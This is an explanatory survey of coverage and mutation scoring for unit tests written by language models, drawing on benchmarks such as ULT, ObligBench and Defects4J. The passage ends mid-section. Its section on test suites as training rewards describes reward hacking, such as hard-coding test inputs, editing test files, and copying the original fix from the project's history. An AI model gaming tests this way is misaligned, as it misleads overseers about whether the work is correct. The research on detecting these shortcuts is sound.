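# Coverage of unit tests generated by language models for code verification

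## What a unit test checks and how test suites are scored

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code, usually a single function, on chosen inputs and checks the result. Developers collect these tests into a suite and run it whenever the code changes. Language models now write many of these tests, often for code that a language model also wrote. Researchers also use test suites to score models on benchmarks and to reward them during training when their programs pass. All these uses treat a program that passes as correct. How safe that assumption is depends on which inputs the suite tries and what it compares the results with.

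### Inputs and oracles

Take a function that sets an admission fee: 5 from age 65, and 10 below that age.

```python
def fee(age):
    price = 10
    if age >= 65:
        price = 5
    return price
```

A test of this function might be the single line `assert fee(70) == 5`. The input is 70, and the rest of the line is the oracle, the part of the test that specifies the correct result. Inputs are easy to generate, since any random number generator can supply ages. The expected result, 5, is harder to obtain, and testers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

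Language models also have difficulty with the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, and examined by hand why each incorrect test was wrong. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 88.89% of the errors were in the expected output and 11.11% were in the input. On every other benchmark, the expected output accounted for roughly 80% or more of the errors.

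An expected output can come from a description of the task, the code under test, or a reference solution. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, identifies these and four other sources. It classifies oracles by the evidence one would cite to defend a verdict, and each source relies on its own assumption.

Someone who writes a test from a description, such as a docstring, requirement or bug report, assumes that the description determines the expected result and that they have read it correctly. For example, "5 from age 65" specifies what a 65-year-old pays, but "Seniors pay 5" would leave this unclear because it doesn't say at what age someone counts as a senior.

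Working from the code under test is easier. The writer runs `fee(65)`, or reads the function and works out what it returns, and records the answer as the expected output. This assumes the code is already right. Such a test will catch a later change in behaviour, but not a bug that was already there when the writer recorded the answer.

A reference solution is a program or patch that the tester takes as correct and uses to compute expected outputs. This assumes that the reference is right and does not share its mistakes with the program being tested. Mughal and Bilal propose a conceptual ordering, which they did not measure, with an independently developed reference at the strong end and agreement among several programs from the same model at the weak end. They also allow that a good reference can be better than a bad specification.

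The finished test doesn't show which source its author used. `assert fee(65) == 5` looks the same in all three cases. Just over half of the studies in the review reach their verdicts without a specification.

### Coverage and mutation score

Nobody can run a function on every possible input, so testers need some way to judge a suite short of that. The oldest habit is to measure how much of the code it executes:

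- line coverage = lines the suite executes ÷ lines it could execute
- branch coverage = decision outcomes the suite takes ÷ decision outcomes possible

Line coverage and branch coverage can differ. A single call, `fee(70)`, executes all four lines in the function's body, so line coverage is 4 of 4. But the call covers only the case where `age >= 65` is true, so branch coverage is 1 of 2. *Branch coverage measurement*, from the documentation of the Python tool coverage.py, uses the same pattern, an `if` with no `else`, to explain why branch coverage is useful. When branch measurement is on, the tool adds lines and branches together in one fraction, so a published "coverage" figure may combine both.

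Adding `fee(20)` brings both measures to 100%. Suppose a suite, Suite A, makes these two calls and asserts only that the function returns something. It has full coverage, but it would still pass if the fee for pensioners were 500. *Real world mutation testing*, from the Java testing tool PIT, explains that coverage can identify only code that is definitely untested. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a test that fails because its own assertion is incorrect can still increase coverage.

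Mutation testing evaluates the oracle. A tool makes copies of the code, called mutants, introduces one small fault into each, and runs the suite on every mutant. A suite "kills" a mutant when at least one test fails on it.

- mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants generated

One mutant of the fee function moves the boundary from `>= 65` to `> 65`, another changes the 5 to 6, and a third changes the 10 to 11. These are ordinary mutations, as PIT swaps `>=` for `>` by default and has an optional rule that replaces a constant with the next number up. Suite B makes the same two calls as Suite A but asserts the exact fees. Suite C adds a third test, at age 65.

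| Suite | Tests | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ages 70 and 20, result is not empty | 100% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| B | age 70 pays 5, age 20 pays 10 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 3 |
| C | as B, and age 65 pays 5 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |

Suite B misses the moved boundary because it tests ages 70 and 20, and only a 65-year-old pays a different price under `>= 65` and `> 65`. According to PIT's developers, suites like A are rare in practice, and suites that test the code only partly, like B, are much more common. A and B are both weak, meaning that they accept some wrong programs.

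Published mutation scores use different denominators. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports a raw score, which divides the number of killed mutants by all generated mutants, and a normalized score, which divides it by only the mutants whose altered code the suite executes. A suite whose only test checks that a 20-year-old pays 10 never reaches the line that sets the price to 5. It kills one of three mutants, for a raw score of 33%, and one of the two it reaches, for a normalized score of 50%. Some mutants are also not faults. If ages are whole numbers, replacing `>= 65` with `> 64` does not change the function's behaviour, so no correct test can kill that mutant. No general procedure can find all such equivalent mutants, so a score below 100% does not always mean that a test is missing.

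### When the code under test is wrong

Now suppose the developer had typed `age > 65`, so the actual code contains the boundary fault. A model that works from the description should still assert that a 65-year-old pays 5, but a model that reads the code may well assert 10.

The way to tell such tests apart is to run each one twice, on the faulty code and on the corrected code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests by the four possible outcomes:

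| Example test | On the faulty code | On the corrected code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| age 65 pays 5 | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| age 65 pays 10 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| age 20 pays 10 | passes | passes | passing on both |
| age 70 pays 6 | fails | fails | failing on both |

Developers want fault-revealing tests. A fault-enforcing test is worse than no test, because it passes when it is added to the suite and then fails when someone fixes the boundary. Whoever made the fix then has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. A test that fails on both versions is a bad test. A test that passes on both doesn't help find this bug, but it does no harm and may catch another one later.

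The usual workflow for generating tests makes tests that enforce faults more likely. When a developer's new test fails, the developer checks whether the code or the test is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues observe that test generators built on language models generally treat the code as correct, and repair or discard any test that fails on it. Applied to the faulty fee function, that rule discards "age 65 pays 5" and keeps "age 65 pays 10". Every remaining test passes on the faulty code, so it either enforces the fault or is unrelated to it. Zhao and colleagues trace this practice to earlier generators such as EvoSuite, which record the behaviour of the current version so that later versions can be checked against it. That is reasonable if the current version works.

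Neither coverage nor mutation score shows whether a suite was written to match faulty code. For example, a suite written from the faulty function might test that a 70-year-old pays 5, a 20-year-old pays 10 and a 65-year-old pays 10. These tests cover every line and branch, and they kill all three mutants of the function: 5 changed to 6, 10 changed to 11, and `> 65` changed to `>= 65`. The last mutant is the correct program, so the suite gets its perfect mutation score partly by rejecting correct code.

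Mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the unaltered code, since otherwise a failure on a mutant would not show that the test had detected the mutation. Testers therefore have to drop any test that fails on the unaltered code, including the one that reveals the fault. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues do not compute mutation scores on buggy code. They count a bug as detected when at least one test is fault-revealing, meaning that it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one.

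### Test suites as rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for coding, a model writes several programs for the same task. An automatic check, usually a test suite, scores each program, and training makes programs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward may be given only if a program passes every test, or it may be the share of tests passed, as in the experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026).

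*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers build training tasks from real software projects. They take a change that fixed a reported problem, separate the fix from its tests, and restore the project to its state before the fix. The model has to repair the code, and the tests determine its reward. The team keeps a task only if the test suite fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. This excludes suites that can't detect the original bug, but it tries each suite on only one wrong program, and a model in training will produce many others.

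A test suite can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong program that passes every test, and training reinforces whatever produced it. A false negative is a correct program that the suite rejects, and training pushes the model away from a correct answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put the two errors into one number:

- false-positive rate = probability that a wrong program earns the reward
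- false-negative rate = probability that a correct program does not
- J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect suite has J = 1. At J = 0, a wrong program is as likely to earn the reward as a correct one. In the researchers' mathematical model of training, wrong programs gradually disappear if J is positive and become dominant if it is negative. Either change is slower when J is closer to zero. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

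This may be forgiving when errors are random. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with three tests each, and sometimes inverted every test result for a group of attempts. If this happens with probability p, both error rates equal p and J is 1 − 2p. They derive that the average push towards correct programs is also multiplied by 1 − 2p, before a clipping step that complicates the relationship. With 20% of groups inverted, the model scored within one percentage point of one trained on clean rewards, though the confidence interval allowed for a loss of nearly three points.

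The errors of weak suites, however, are systematic. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time the model encountered a task, and they say that this does not represent a persistent blind spot. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) likewise notes that natural false positives belong to particular tasks, recur on every attempt, and err only towards rewarding wrong code. Suppose a model's attempts at the fee function are all either correct or off by one at the boundary, and Suite B supplies the reward. Every attempt passes, so the false-positive rate on this task is 1, the false-negative rate is 0, and J is 0. Training on this task would then provide no signal favouring the correct version, even if the average error rate over thousands of other tasks were low.

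False negatives are harder to identify. One wrong program that passes proves a suite weak, but a program that fails may be wrong or may be a correct program that the suite rejects, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They give an example from Django, a Python web framework, where a bug report was a request to stop a date-entry form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The developers' test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0" for such input, a value that isn't in the report, so a fix that returns what the user typed stops the crash but fails the test.

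Unit tests may often check for details that the bug report leaves open. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models rate the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs with developer-written tests, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks for this problem. When a model loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. Some of those patches could still be wrong, since looser tests can also accept bad code. When a model was made to loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failing patches passed, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence of the problem than the 61% alone.

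There is one more distinction to draw, among the programs that pass when they shouldn't. Here is a version of the fee function that satisfies Suite B:

```python
def fee(age):
    return 5 if age == 70 else 10
```

So does the version with `age > 65`. That version is a genuine attempt with a boundary mistake, and it passes because the suite doesn't test age 65. The version above fits the test without attempting the task. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. Both programs earn the same reward, so the score can't distinguish them. Better tests catch mistakes more reliably than they catch reward hacking. Suite C rejects both programs, but changing the condition to `age in (65, 70)` is enough to pass it, and a model that can edit the test files can pass without writing a working function.

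To measure exploitation without counting lucky passes, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests so that they contradict the task description. In the fee example, the description would still say that a 70-year-old pays 5, but the test would require 6. The researchers tell the model to follow the description where the two conflict. A program that follows the description must then fail the altered test, so passing it is evidence of a shortcut.

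Some shortcuts leave no trace in the finished program, so tests cannot detect them. The Qwen Team reports models that looked up the original fix online or found it in the project's history. The copied patch may be correct, in which case it is not a false positive. The team therefore also monitors the commands a model runs while working on its answer.

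## Coverage and mutation scores on complex functions: ULT and ObligBench

Three well-chosen calls are enough to test the fee function thoroughly. Functions in real projects often have many more branches and take inputs that are harder to construct, such as files or data tables. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 applied model-written tests to such functions and measured how much of the code the tests execute and check, and which inputs they leave out.

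### ULT: real functions without published tests

*TESTEVAL* (2024), an early benchmark for this task, has models write tests for 210 Python programs from LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles. Solutions to these puzzles are widely available online, so a model may have seen both the programs and tests for them in training. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ULT (UnLeakedTestbench), a set built to avoid this problem.

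The functions in ULT come from The Stack v2, a large public collection of openly licensed code. Its builders kept Python functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10. This measure counts the independent paths through a function, and is 2 for the fee function. They removed functions that depend on other code in the same project, and functions that would not run on at least three different inputs even after GPT-4o had tried to repair them. They also searched the collection for existing tests of each function, looking for names like `test_fee` and lines that begin with `assert fee`, and removed every function with a match. This left 3,909 functions with an average complexity of 14.87. The search can miss tests that follow another naming style, and the models may still have seen the functions themselves.

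A companion set, PLT (PreLeakedTestbench), puts back the functions for which the search did find tests. It has 18,169 functions, including all of ULT.

Huang and colleagues tried 12 open-weight models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, including CodeLlama, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model read a function and wrote one test. It then wrote four more, and each time the prompt contained the earlier tests and asked for a different one. These are the averages over the 12 models:

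| Measure | ULT | PLT | TestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests that are correct | 12.69% | 48.42% | 57.74% |
| Line coverage, one test | 36.22% | 39.62% | 87.81% |
| Line coverage, five tests | 45.10% | 55.13% | 92.18% |
| Branch coverage, one test | 17.48% | 20.20% | 69.77% |
| Branch coverage, five tests | 30.22% | 40.07% | 82.04% |
| Mutation score, one test | 20.32% | 28.93% | 40.35% |
| Mutation score, five tests | 40.21% | 50.80% | 49.69% |

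A correct test is one that runs and whose assertion holds for the function. (The paper's abstract gives 41.32% accuracy on ULT, but its results table has 12.57% for five tests.)

The coverage figures must include tests with wrong assertions, because the average line coverage of one test on ULT is higher than 12.69%, the maximum possible if only correct tests counted. TestEval also counts tests with wrong assertions. A mutation score requires a test that passes on the original function, yet the one-test mutation score on ULT is also higher than 12.69%. The average therefore probably leaves out functions whose test failed, which would make it a score for only the functions that models could test correctly. The mutation scores for TestEval may also contain a copying error, since three models have exactly the same results for one, two and five tests.

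The number of paths explains little of the large drop in coverage from TestEval to ULT, since the TestEval programs have an average complexity of 12.35. On programs with a complexity between 10 and 20, five tests by a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama covered close to 70% of branches on TestEval and less than 30% on ULT. Within ULT, though, every model's coverage declined as complexity rose. Even after 20 tests per function, line and branch coverage on ULT stayed below 60%.

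Huang and colleagues think that memorised puzzles explain much of the difference. On TestEval, 72.86% of DeepSeek-Coder-33B's first tests were correct, but accuracy fell to 42.55% over 20 tests. Its accuracy on ULT was low throughout. They suspect that the model first recalls a test it has seen and then has to work out new ones. This is plausible, but accuracy could also fall because the easy examples run out and the expected output is harder to work out for the rest. The real functions in ULT may also need more elaborate inputs than puzzles do, since they can use libraries such as pandas, which handles data tables.

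The comparison with PLT is a more direct test of memorisation. If the published figures are simple averages over functions, subtracting ULT's share from PLT gives the results for functions with published tests alone. About 58% of the first tests for those functions were correct, over four times the rate on ULT, but they covered only about 21% of branches, against 17.48% on ULT. The coverage gap was wider with five tests. Huang and colleagues argue that leakage must be the cause of these differences, because they built both sets in the same way. But developers choose which functions to test, and they may prefer functions with simple inputs and predictable results, which would also be easier for models to test.

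The 12 models are now old, and current ones cover much more. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, then had three coding agents, which can edit files and run commands, write new suites: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. On average, the agents' suites had higher line coverage and mutation scores than the human ones. Their lead was smaller on larger projects, and on projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines Codex's suites scored about the same as the human ones.

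Part of the agents' lead came from writing more tests. Claude Code wrote over seven times as many as the developers and covered 2.2 lines per test, compared with 8.5 for the developers and 11.6 for Codex. In 55.7% of the 675 Codex runs they examined, the researchers found no sign that the agent had tried to measure its coverage. Without that measurement, Codex could check that its tests passed but not which code they missed.

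High coverage figures sometimes cover only the test suites that run. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports coverage above 90% for GPT-5.2, but only for classes with a working suite. With one prompt, GPT-5.2 produced working suites for 46 classes without its reasoning mode and 78 with it.

### Executing code without checking it

Model-written suites can come close to Suite A, which executed the whole fee function but killed no mutants. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote tests for a Java version of HumanEval. In an extreme case, its tests for one method reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%.

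Suites that kill about half of the mutants are more common. For *Impact of Code Context and Prompting Strategies on Automated Unit Test Generation*, Walczak, Tomalak and Laskowski (2025) wrote 12 Python methods for a shopping cart and made the mutants by hand. Six models each wrote two suites from the full code, one with each of two prompts. Nine of the 12 suites reached 98% branch coverage, the highest possible through the cart's public methods. Seven of those nine killed between 41% and 54% of the mutants, and the other two, both by Gemini 2.5 Pro, killed 86% and 87%. A professional developer's suite also reached 98% branch coverage but killed only 44% of the mutants, so the gap between coverage and mutation score is not unique to models.

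Wang and colleagues use a date checker to show what such suites miss. The code rejects a date if `day < 1`, and one mutant changes this condition to `day <= 1`, which also rejects the first of the month. As with the fee function, only a test at the boundary, here day 1, kills the mutant. Llama usually chose day 0 or a valid day further from the boundary.

Their remedy, MUTGEN, tells the model which mutants its tests have missed:

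1. The mutation tool PIT runs the current tests and reports where each mutant is, what it changes, and whether the tests killed it, executed it without noticing, or never reached it.
2. MUTGEN puts this report into a prompt with the code and a short summary of what the code does, which replaces the original comments. It asks the model for tests that differ from the existing ones.
3. If a new test fails on the original code, the model gets the error message and tries to repair the test.
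4. Tests that pass join the suite, and the cycle repeats, up to four times in the main experiment.

After a single cycle, MUTGEN averaged a mutation score of 89.5% on 104 HumanEval methods, compared with 77.9% for a plain prompt. On 100 harder methods from LeetCode, it averaged 89.1%, compared with 69.9%. Branch coverage rose by only two or three percentage points because it was already above 92%. On the date checker, plain prompting stayed at a mutation score of 53% over four rounds, while MUTGEN killed every mutant after two. Mutation feedback explains only part of these gains. When the researchers removed one component at a time, going back to the original comments lowered scores the most.

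After four cycles, 178 of the 3,044 mutants had survived. The tests had executed 104 of them without detecting the change and had never reached the other 74. On the HumanEval methods, the tests killed only 18 of the 26 mutants that delete a call to a method that returns nothing, probably because the deleted call often has an effect that the output doesn't show. On the LeetCode methods, no test reached 11 of the 26 mutants that make a method always return true, so those 11 survived. Some mutants were in dead code, which no input can reach.

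Like other generators, MUTGEN treats the original code as correct when it repairs tests. If the code returns a different value from the one a test expects, the prompt instructs the model to change the expected value to match. If an assertion that a condition is true fails, the model is instructed to assert that the condition is false. On faulty code, these repairs would make a test that reveals a fault enforce it instead, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can produce incorrect oracles.

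Better inputs can also raise coverage without improving the checks as much. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (Deljouyi, Panichella and Zaidman, 2026) combines a language model with EvoSuite, an older Java test generator that evolves tests by mutating and recombining them. Language-processing libraries are hard for EvoSuite because random strings rarely form meaningful input. For example, one CoreNLP method acts only on verbs that contain an underscore, such as "gave_up", and carry the right grammatical tag. In the combined tool, LLMSuite, GPT-4o writes new tests whenever the search has made no progress for 20 generations, and EvoSuite then evolves those tests.

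On 100 classes from five libraries, LLMSuite raised median branch coverage from 53.33% with EvoSuite alone to 68.60%, and the median mutation score from 58% to 63%. Tests by GPT-4o alone did worse on both, at 32.64% and 38.26%. Deljouyi and colleagues attribute the small rise in mutation score to the assertions, which LLMSuite takes from EvoSuite instead of the model. This explanation is consistent with the results, but they haven't tested it, since none of their variants kept the model's own assertions.

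Even a high mutation score is only indirect evidence that tests find real bugs, and Zhao and colleagues examine when the two go together. A developer also can't tell from a single score which inputs or checks to add.

### ObligBench: inputs and paths that tests leave out

Shi and colleagues built a set of Java functions, ObligBench, and a scoring method, BlindSpotEval, to find out which kinds of behaviour go untested. They use fixed rules to derive a list of "obligations" from each function's code. These are the inputs tests should try, the paths they should exercise, and the results they should check.

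The 895 complex functions in ObligBench are in the top 5% of a sample from The Stack v2 by cyclomatic complexity or by a related measure that also penalises nesting. Their median length is 35 lines. Another 700 functions serve as a simple comparison set, with a median of three lines and no branches. The researchers searched the collection for tests of the complex functions and found none.

Four models wrote tests for the complex functions: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each used four prompting methods:

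- Zero-shot prompting asks for the tests directly.
- Intention-planning has the model first write a plan of the behaviour, inputs, branches and exceptions to test.
- Mutation-feedback adds one round in which the model sees the mutants that survived its planned tests.
- Panta is an existing tool that manages the generation and makes one attempt at repair.

This gave 14,320 "tests", each a whole test file for one function. Of these, 10.0% did not compile, and another 9.7% crashed, timed out or failed. The failures include 623 files whose assertions did not match the function's behavior. A further 7.5% were placeholders that Panta produced instead of real tests, and the researchers could not classify 0.7%. They scored the remaining 72.1%. GPT-5.4 had the smallest share of files excluded, at 13.4%, compared with 65.3% for Qwen.

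The first of BlindSpotEval's three measures, boundary-value adequacy, concerns which inputs the tests try. Tests should try each number at zero and below zero, try each string or list empty, and replace each object once with `null`, Java's marker for a missing object. When the code compares an input with a constant, tests should also try values below, at and above the constant. A Java version of the fee function would therefore have five obligations: a negative age, age zero, and ages below, at and above 65. Suite B, with ages 70 and 20, meets two, and Suite C, which adds 65, meets three.

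Coverage of true and false inputs was above 93%. The tests tried null in 34.8% of the cases where it applied, an empty value in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. These three kinds make up about three quarters of all input obligations. The actual rates may be higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests. Two of the researchers checked the analysis's classifications of 780 sampled cases and agreed with almost all.

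Tests can reach full branch coverage without checking the null case. Shi and colleagues give the example of a condition that is true if an object is either null or empty. One test with an empty string and another with ordinary text take both branches, but neither uses null.

Control-flow adequacy scores the paths by making larger changes to the code than ordinary mutation testing does. It forces each `if` condition to be always true and then always false, and gives half a point for each change that the tests detect. It also empties the blocks that handle particular cases or errors, and removes statements that raise errors. A path that the tests never take scores zero.

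The lowest score was 0.100, for catch blocks, which contain the code that runs after an error. Default blocks, which handle any value without a case of its own, scored 0.312, and `if` conditions scored 0.448. To reach a catch block, a test may have to make something else fail, such as a file operation or a network connection. Emptying the block might also have no effect that a test can detect, for example if the block only writes to a log. In that case even a good test would score zero, so 0.100 may underestimate the tests.

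The same tests scored much higher under PIT. Their score for `if` conditions was 0.927, partly because PIT gave a condition full credit when the tests killed any one of its mutants. PIT also created no mutants for most catch blocks, and created them for only 1.4% of the statements that raise errors.

The third measure, oracle strength, is how well the assertions detect wrong results. Each test change alters a returned value or the type of an error, and it counts as detected only if an assertion fails or the test rejects the wrong type of error. Other crashes don't count. The measure also excludes results that the tests never reached, so a suite can score well and still miss most paths.

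The assertions were fairly good by this measure, detecting 84.2% of the changes to returned values and 62.5% of the changes to errors. Some tests accepted any error where the function should raise a particular kind. Tests were also weak at checking what objects contain. When the researchers reset a returned object's contents to defaults, the tests detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases.

Together, the scores suggest that the models tended to test ordinary inputs. The models usually wrote reasonable assertions for the results their tests reached, but they often left out the unusual inputs that would have produced other results. Researchers have long found the same tendency in tests written by people.

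Planning helped most with inputs. GPT-5.4 tried null in 33% of cases with zero-shot prompting, 66% with a plan and 69% with mutation feedback, but only 26% with Panta. Feedback was more useful for negative numbers, which GPT-5.4 tried in 43% of cases with a plan alone and 62% with feedback. Gemini showed a similar pattern, while Gemma gained much less on null. But the plan did not help GPT-5.4 with paths, and its score for `if` conditions fell from 72% to 63%. Its best result on catch blocks was only 18%, with Panta. Planning also gave the fewest unusable files, 21.5%, compared with 32.7% for zero-shot prompting. The researchers scored only usable files, so the methods are not compared on exactly the same functions.

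GPT-5.4 and Gemma also wrote tests for the 700 simple functions, and negative and empty inputs were again among the least covered. Complexity alone therefore doesn't explain why models leave these inputs out. Null coverage was better on the simple functions, but this is weak evidence because only 74 parameters could take null. None of the simple functions had a catch block, so catch-block coverage can't be compared.

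In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-Coder-30B to write tests for competition programs and compared the results by how maintainable a commercial tool rated each program. In Java, the median mutation score was about 35% for the least maintainable programs and 95% for the most maintainable. Scores varied so much between individual programs that the rank correlation between maintainability and mutation score was only 0.21. The scores cover only programs whose tests passed.

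### Requirements that the code doesn't contain

Shi and colleagues take their obligations from the code, so their method can't detect a requirement that the developer forgot. If the fee function should also make entry free for children but has no line for this, no obligation will mention a child's age. The rules can also produce unnecessary obligations, because every object parameter gets a null obligation even if the program that calls the function never passes null.

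BlindSpotEval also treats the existing function as correct. If the fee function contained the `age > 65` fault, a test asserting that a 65-year-old pays 5 would fail, and the researchers would record a wrong oracle and exclude the file from the scores. A test asserting 10 would pass and get credit for covering the boundary. The scores can show that tests used an input or detected a change, but not that the expected result was right.

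*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) avoids some of these problems by giving coding agents a written specification and no code. It uses 165 open-source applications, each with a reference suite that another coding agent wrote using the project's own tests and the program's observed behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol turned each reference suite into a detailed specification. Agents then created mutants that each break one requirement, and the researchers kept only those that the reference suite kills.

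Claude Opus 5 had the highest mutation score, 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.1%. The other four models scored below 40%. These scores are not comparable with those from PIT, because the mutants are deliberately narrow, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. The agents mostly interpreted the specifications correctly. Of the tests Opus 5 wrote, 96.1% passed on the reference program, and the application it wrote from the same specification passed 91.8% of the reference tests.

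Mutation scores did not change when agents could run the reference program to look up correct outputs while writing tests. This suggests that the difficulty was again in choosing what to test. For example, one specification requires a `run` command to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignores every path after the first. The test by GPT-5.6 Sol gave the command only one path, so it missed the mutant, while the test by Opus 5 gave it two and detected the mutant.

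## Do coverage and mutation scores predict bug detection? A replication on Defects4J

Real bugs are hard to collect, so researchers use coverage and mutation scores instead, hoping that a suite with a higher score will also catch more of the bugs developers make. Two studies, from 2014 and 2018, cast doubt on this for tests written by people and generated by older tools. Zhao and colleagues repeated both studies with tests written by language models. They found that the scores can be informative, but only when the models write their tests from correct code.

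### Suite size in the earlier studies

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed. Across suites of all sizes, the two usually rose together. For Joda Time, a date and time library, the rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.85, where 1 means that both measures rank the suites identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Among suites of the same size, the correlation fell to about zero.

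They concluded that much of the apparent relationship came from suite size, a confounder that raises both measures. A suite of 300 tests runs more code and kills more mutants than a suite of 30, so the two measures would correlate even if coverage had no effect. Controlling for size lowered the correlation by different amounts in different programs. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation between coverage and raw mutation score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still high enough to be useful.

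Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, asked the same question about mutation scores, using real faults. An earlier study of 357 faults, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, had found a strong correlation but had not held suite size fixed. Papadakis and colleagues used 231 faults from Java programs and 68 from C programs, and drew suites from a pool of developers' tests and automatically generated ones. Most of the Java tests were generated, but a rerun with only the developers' tests showed the same trends. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, and between about 0.05 and 0.20 when it was fixed.

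Even so, the suites with the best mutation scores found more faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to find the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. They attribute the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants, since only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real fault.

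Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, a group that included Holmes, objected to this way of controlling for size. Developers don't set out to write a certain number of tests, and they don't build suites by drawing tests at random. There is also a statistical problem with the 2018 study. A suite either finds a particular fault or doesn't, and a yes-or-no outcome limits how high the correlation can be:

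- maximum correlation = exp(−z²/2) ÷ √(2πp(1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that find the fault, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The formula assumes that mutation scores are normally distributed. The maximum correlation is about 0.80 when half of the suites find the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. In the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool reveal one particular fault. A random suite containing 10% of the pool finds this fault 91% of the time. At that size, even a perfect relationship could not produce a correlation above 0.56, so fixing suite size can make a strong relationship look weak.

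### 318 methods, written up twice

*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) presented a collection of real, reproducible Java bugs, because most testing research relied on seeded ones. The collection now contains 854 bugs from 17 open-source projects. Each bug comes with the buggy and fixed versions of the code, and with developer-written tests that fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one.

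Zhao and colleagues started with the methods that the fixes had changed. They kept the 318 that exist in both the buggy and fixed versions, that a test can call directly, and whose buggy version fails at least one developer's test.

The 11 models were current in 2025:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini
- xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4
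- DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1
- Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Qwen3-Plus

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet ran both with and without their reasoning modes, which brought the total to 13 settings. Each setting produced one suite from the buggy version of each of the 318 methods and one from the fixed version, for a total of 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. The prompt contained the method and parts of the surrounding code, such as the constructor and the other methods of its class.

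A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests was fault-revealing, whichever version the model had read. The two halves of the experiment represent different uses of testing. A suite written from the fixed version is a regression suite, and the bug represents a mistake that someone might make later. A suite written from the buggy version has to reveal a mistake already in the code.

### Three ways to calculate the same correlation

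Zhao and colleagues looked at each relationship in three ways:

- **Within one model:** They drew 100 methods at random, with the suites that one model had written for them, and calculated the average coverage and the share of bugs detected. They repeated this 1,000 times and correlated the two figures over the draws.
- **Pooled:** They put the draws from all the models into one calculation.
- **Across models:** They reduced each of the 13 settings to a single point, using all its suites that compiled, and correlated over the 13 points.

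Comparisons within one model and across models can disagree because differences within a model come from the methods being tested. A short method may be easy to cover but contain a subtle bug, while a long one with poor coverage may have a bug that almost any test would catch. Across models, these differences largely cancel out because every model wrote tests for the same methods.

Suppose one model's tests cover 60% of branches on average and detect 30% of the bugs, while another's cover 80% and detect 45%. The model with higher coverage detects more bugs, but within each model's tests, bugs in well-covered methods could be no more likely to be detected than bugs in other methods. The pooled calculation mixes differences between models with differences between methods within each model.

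### Results for tests written from correct code

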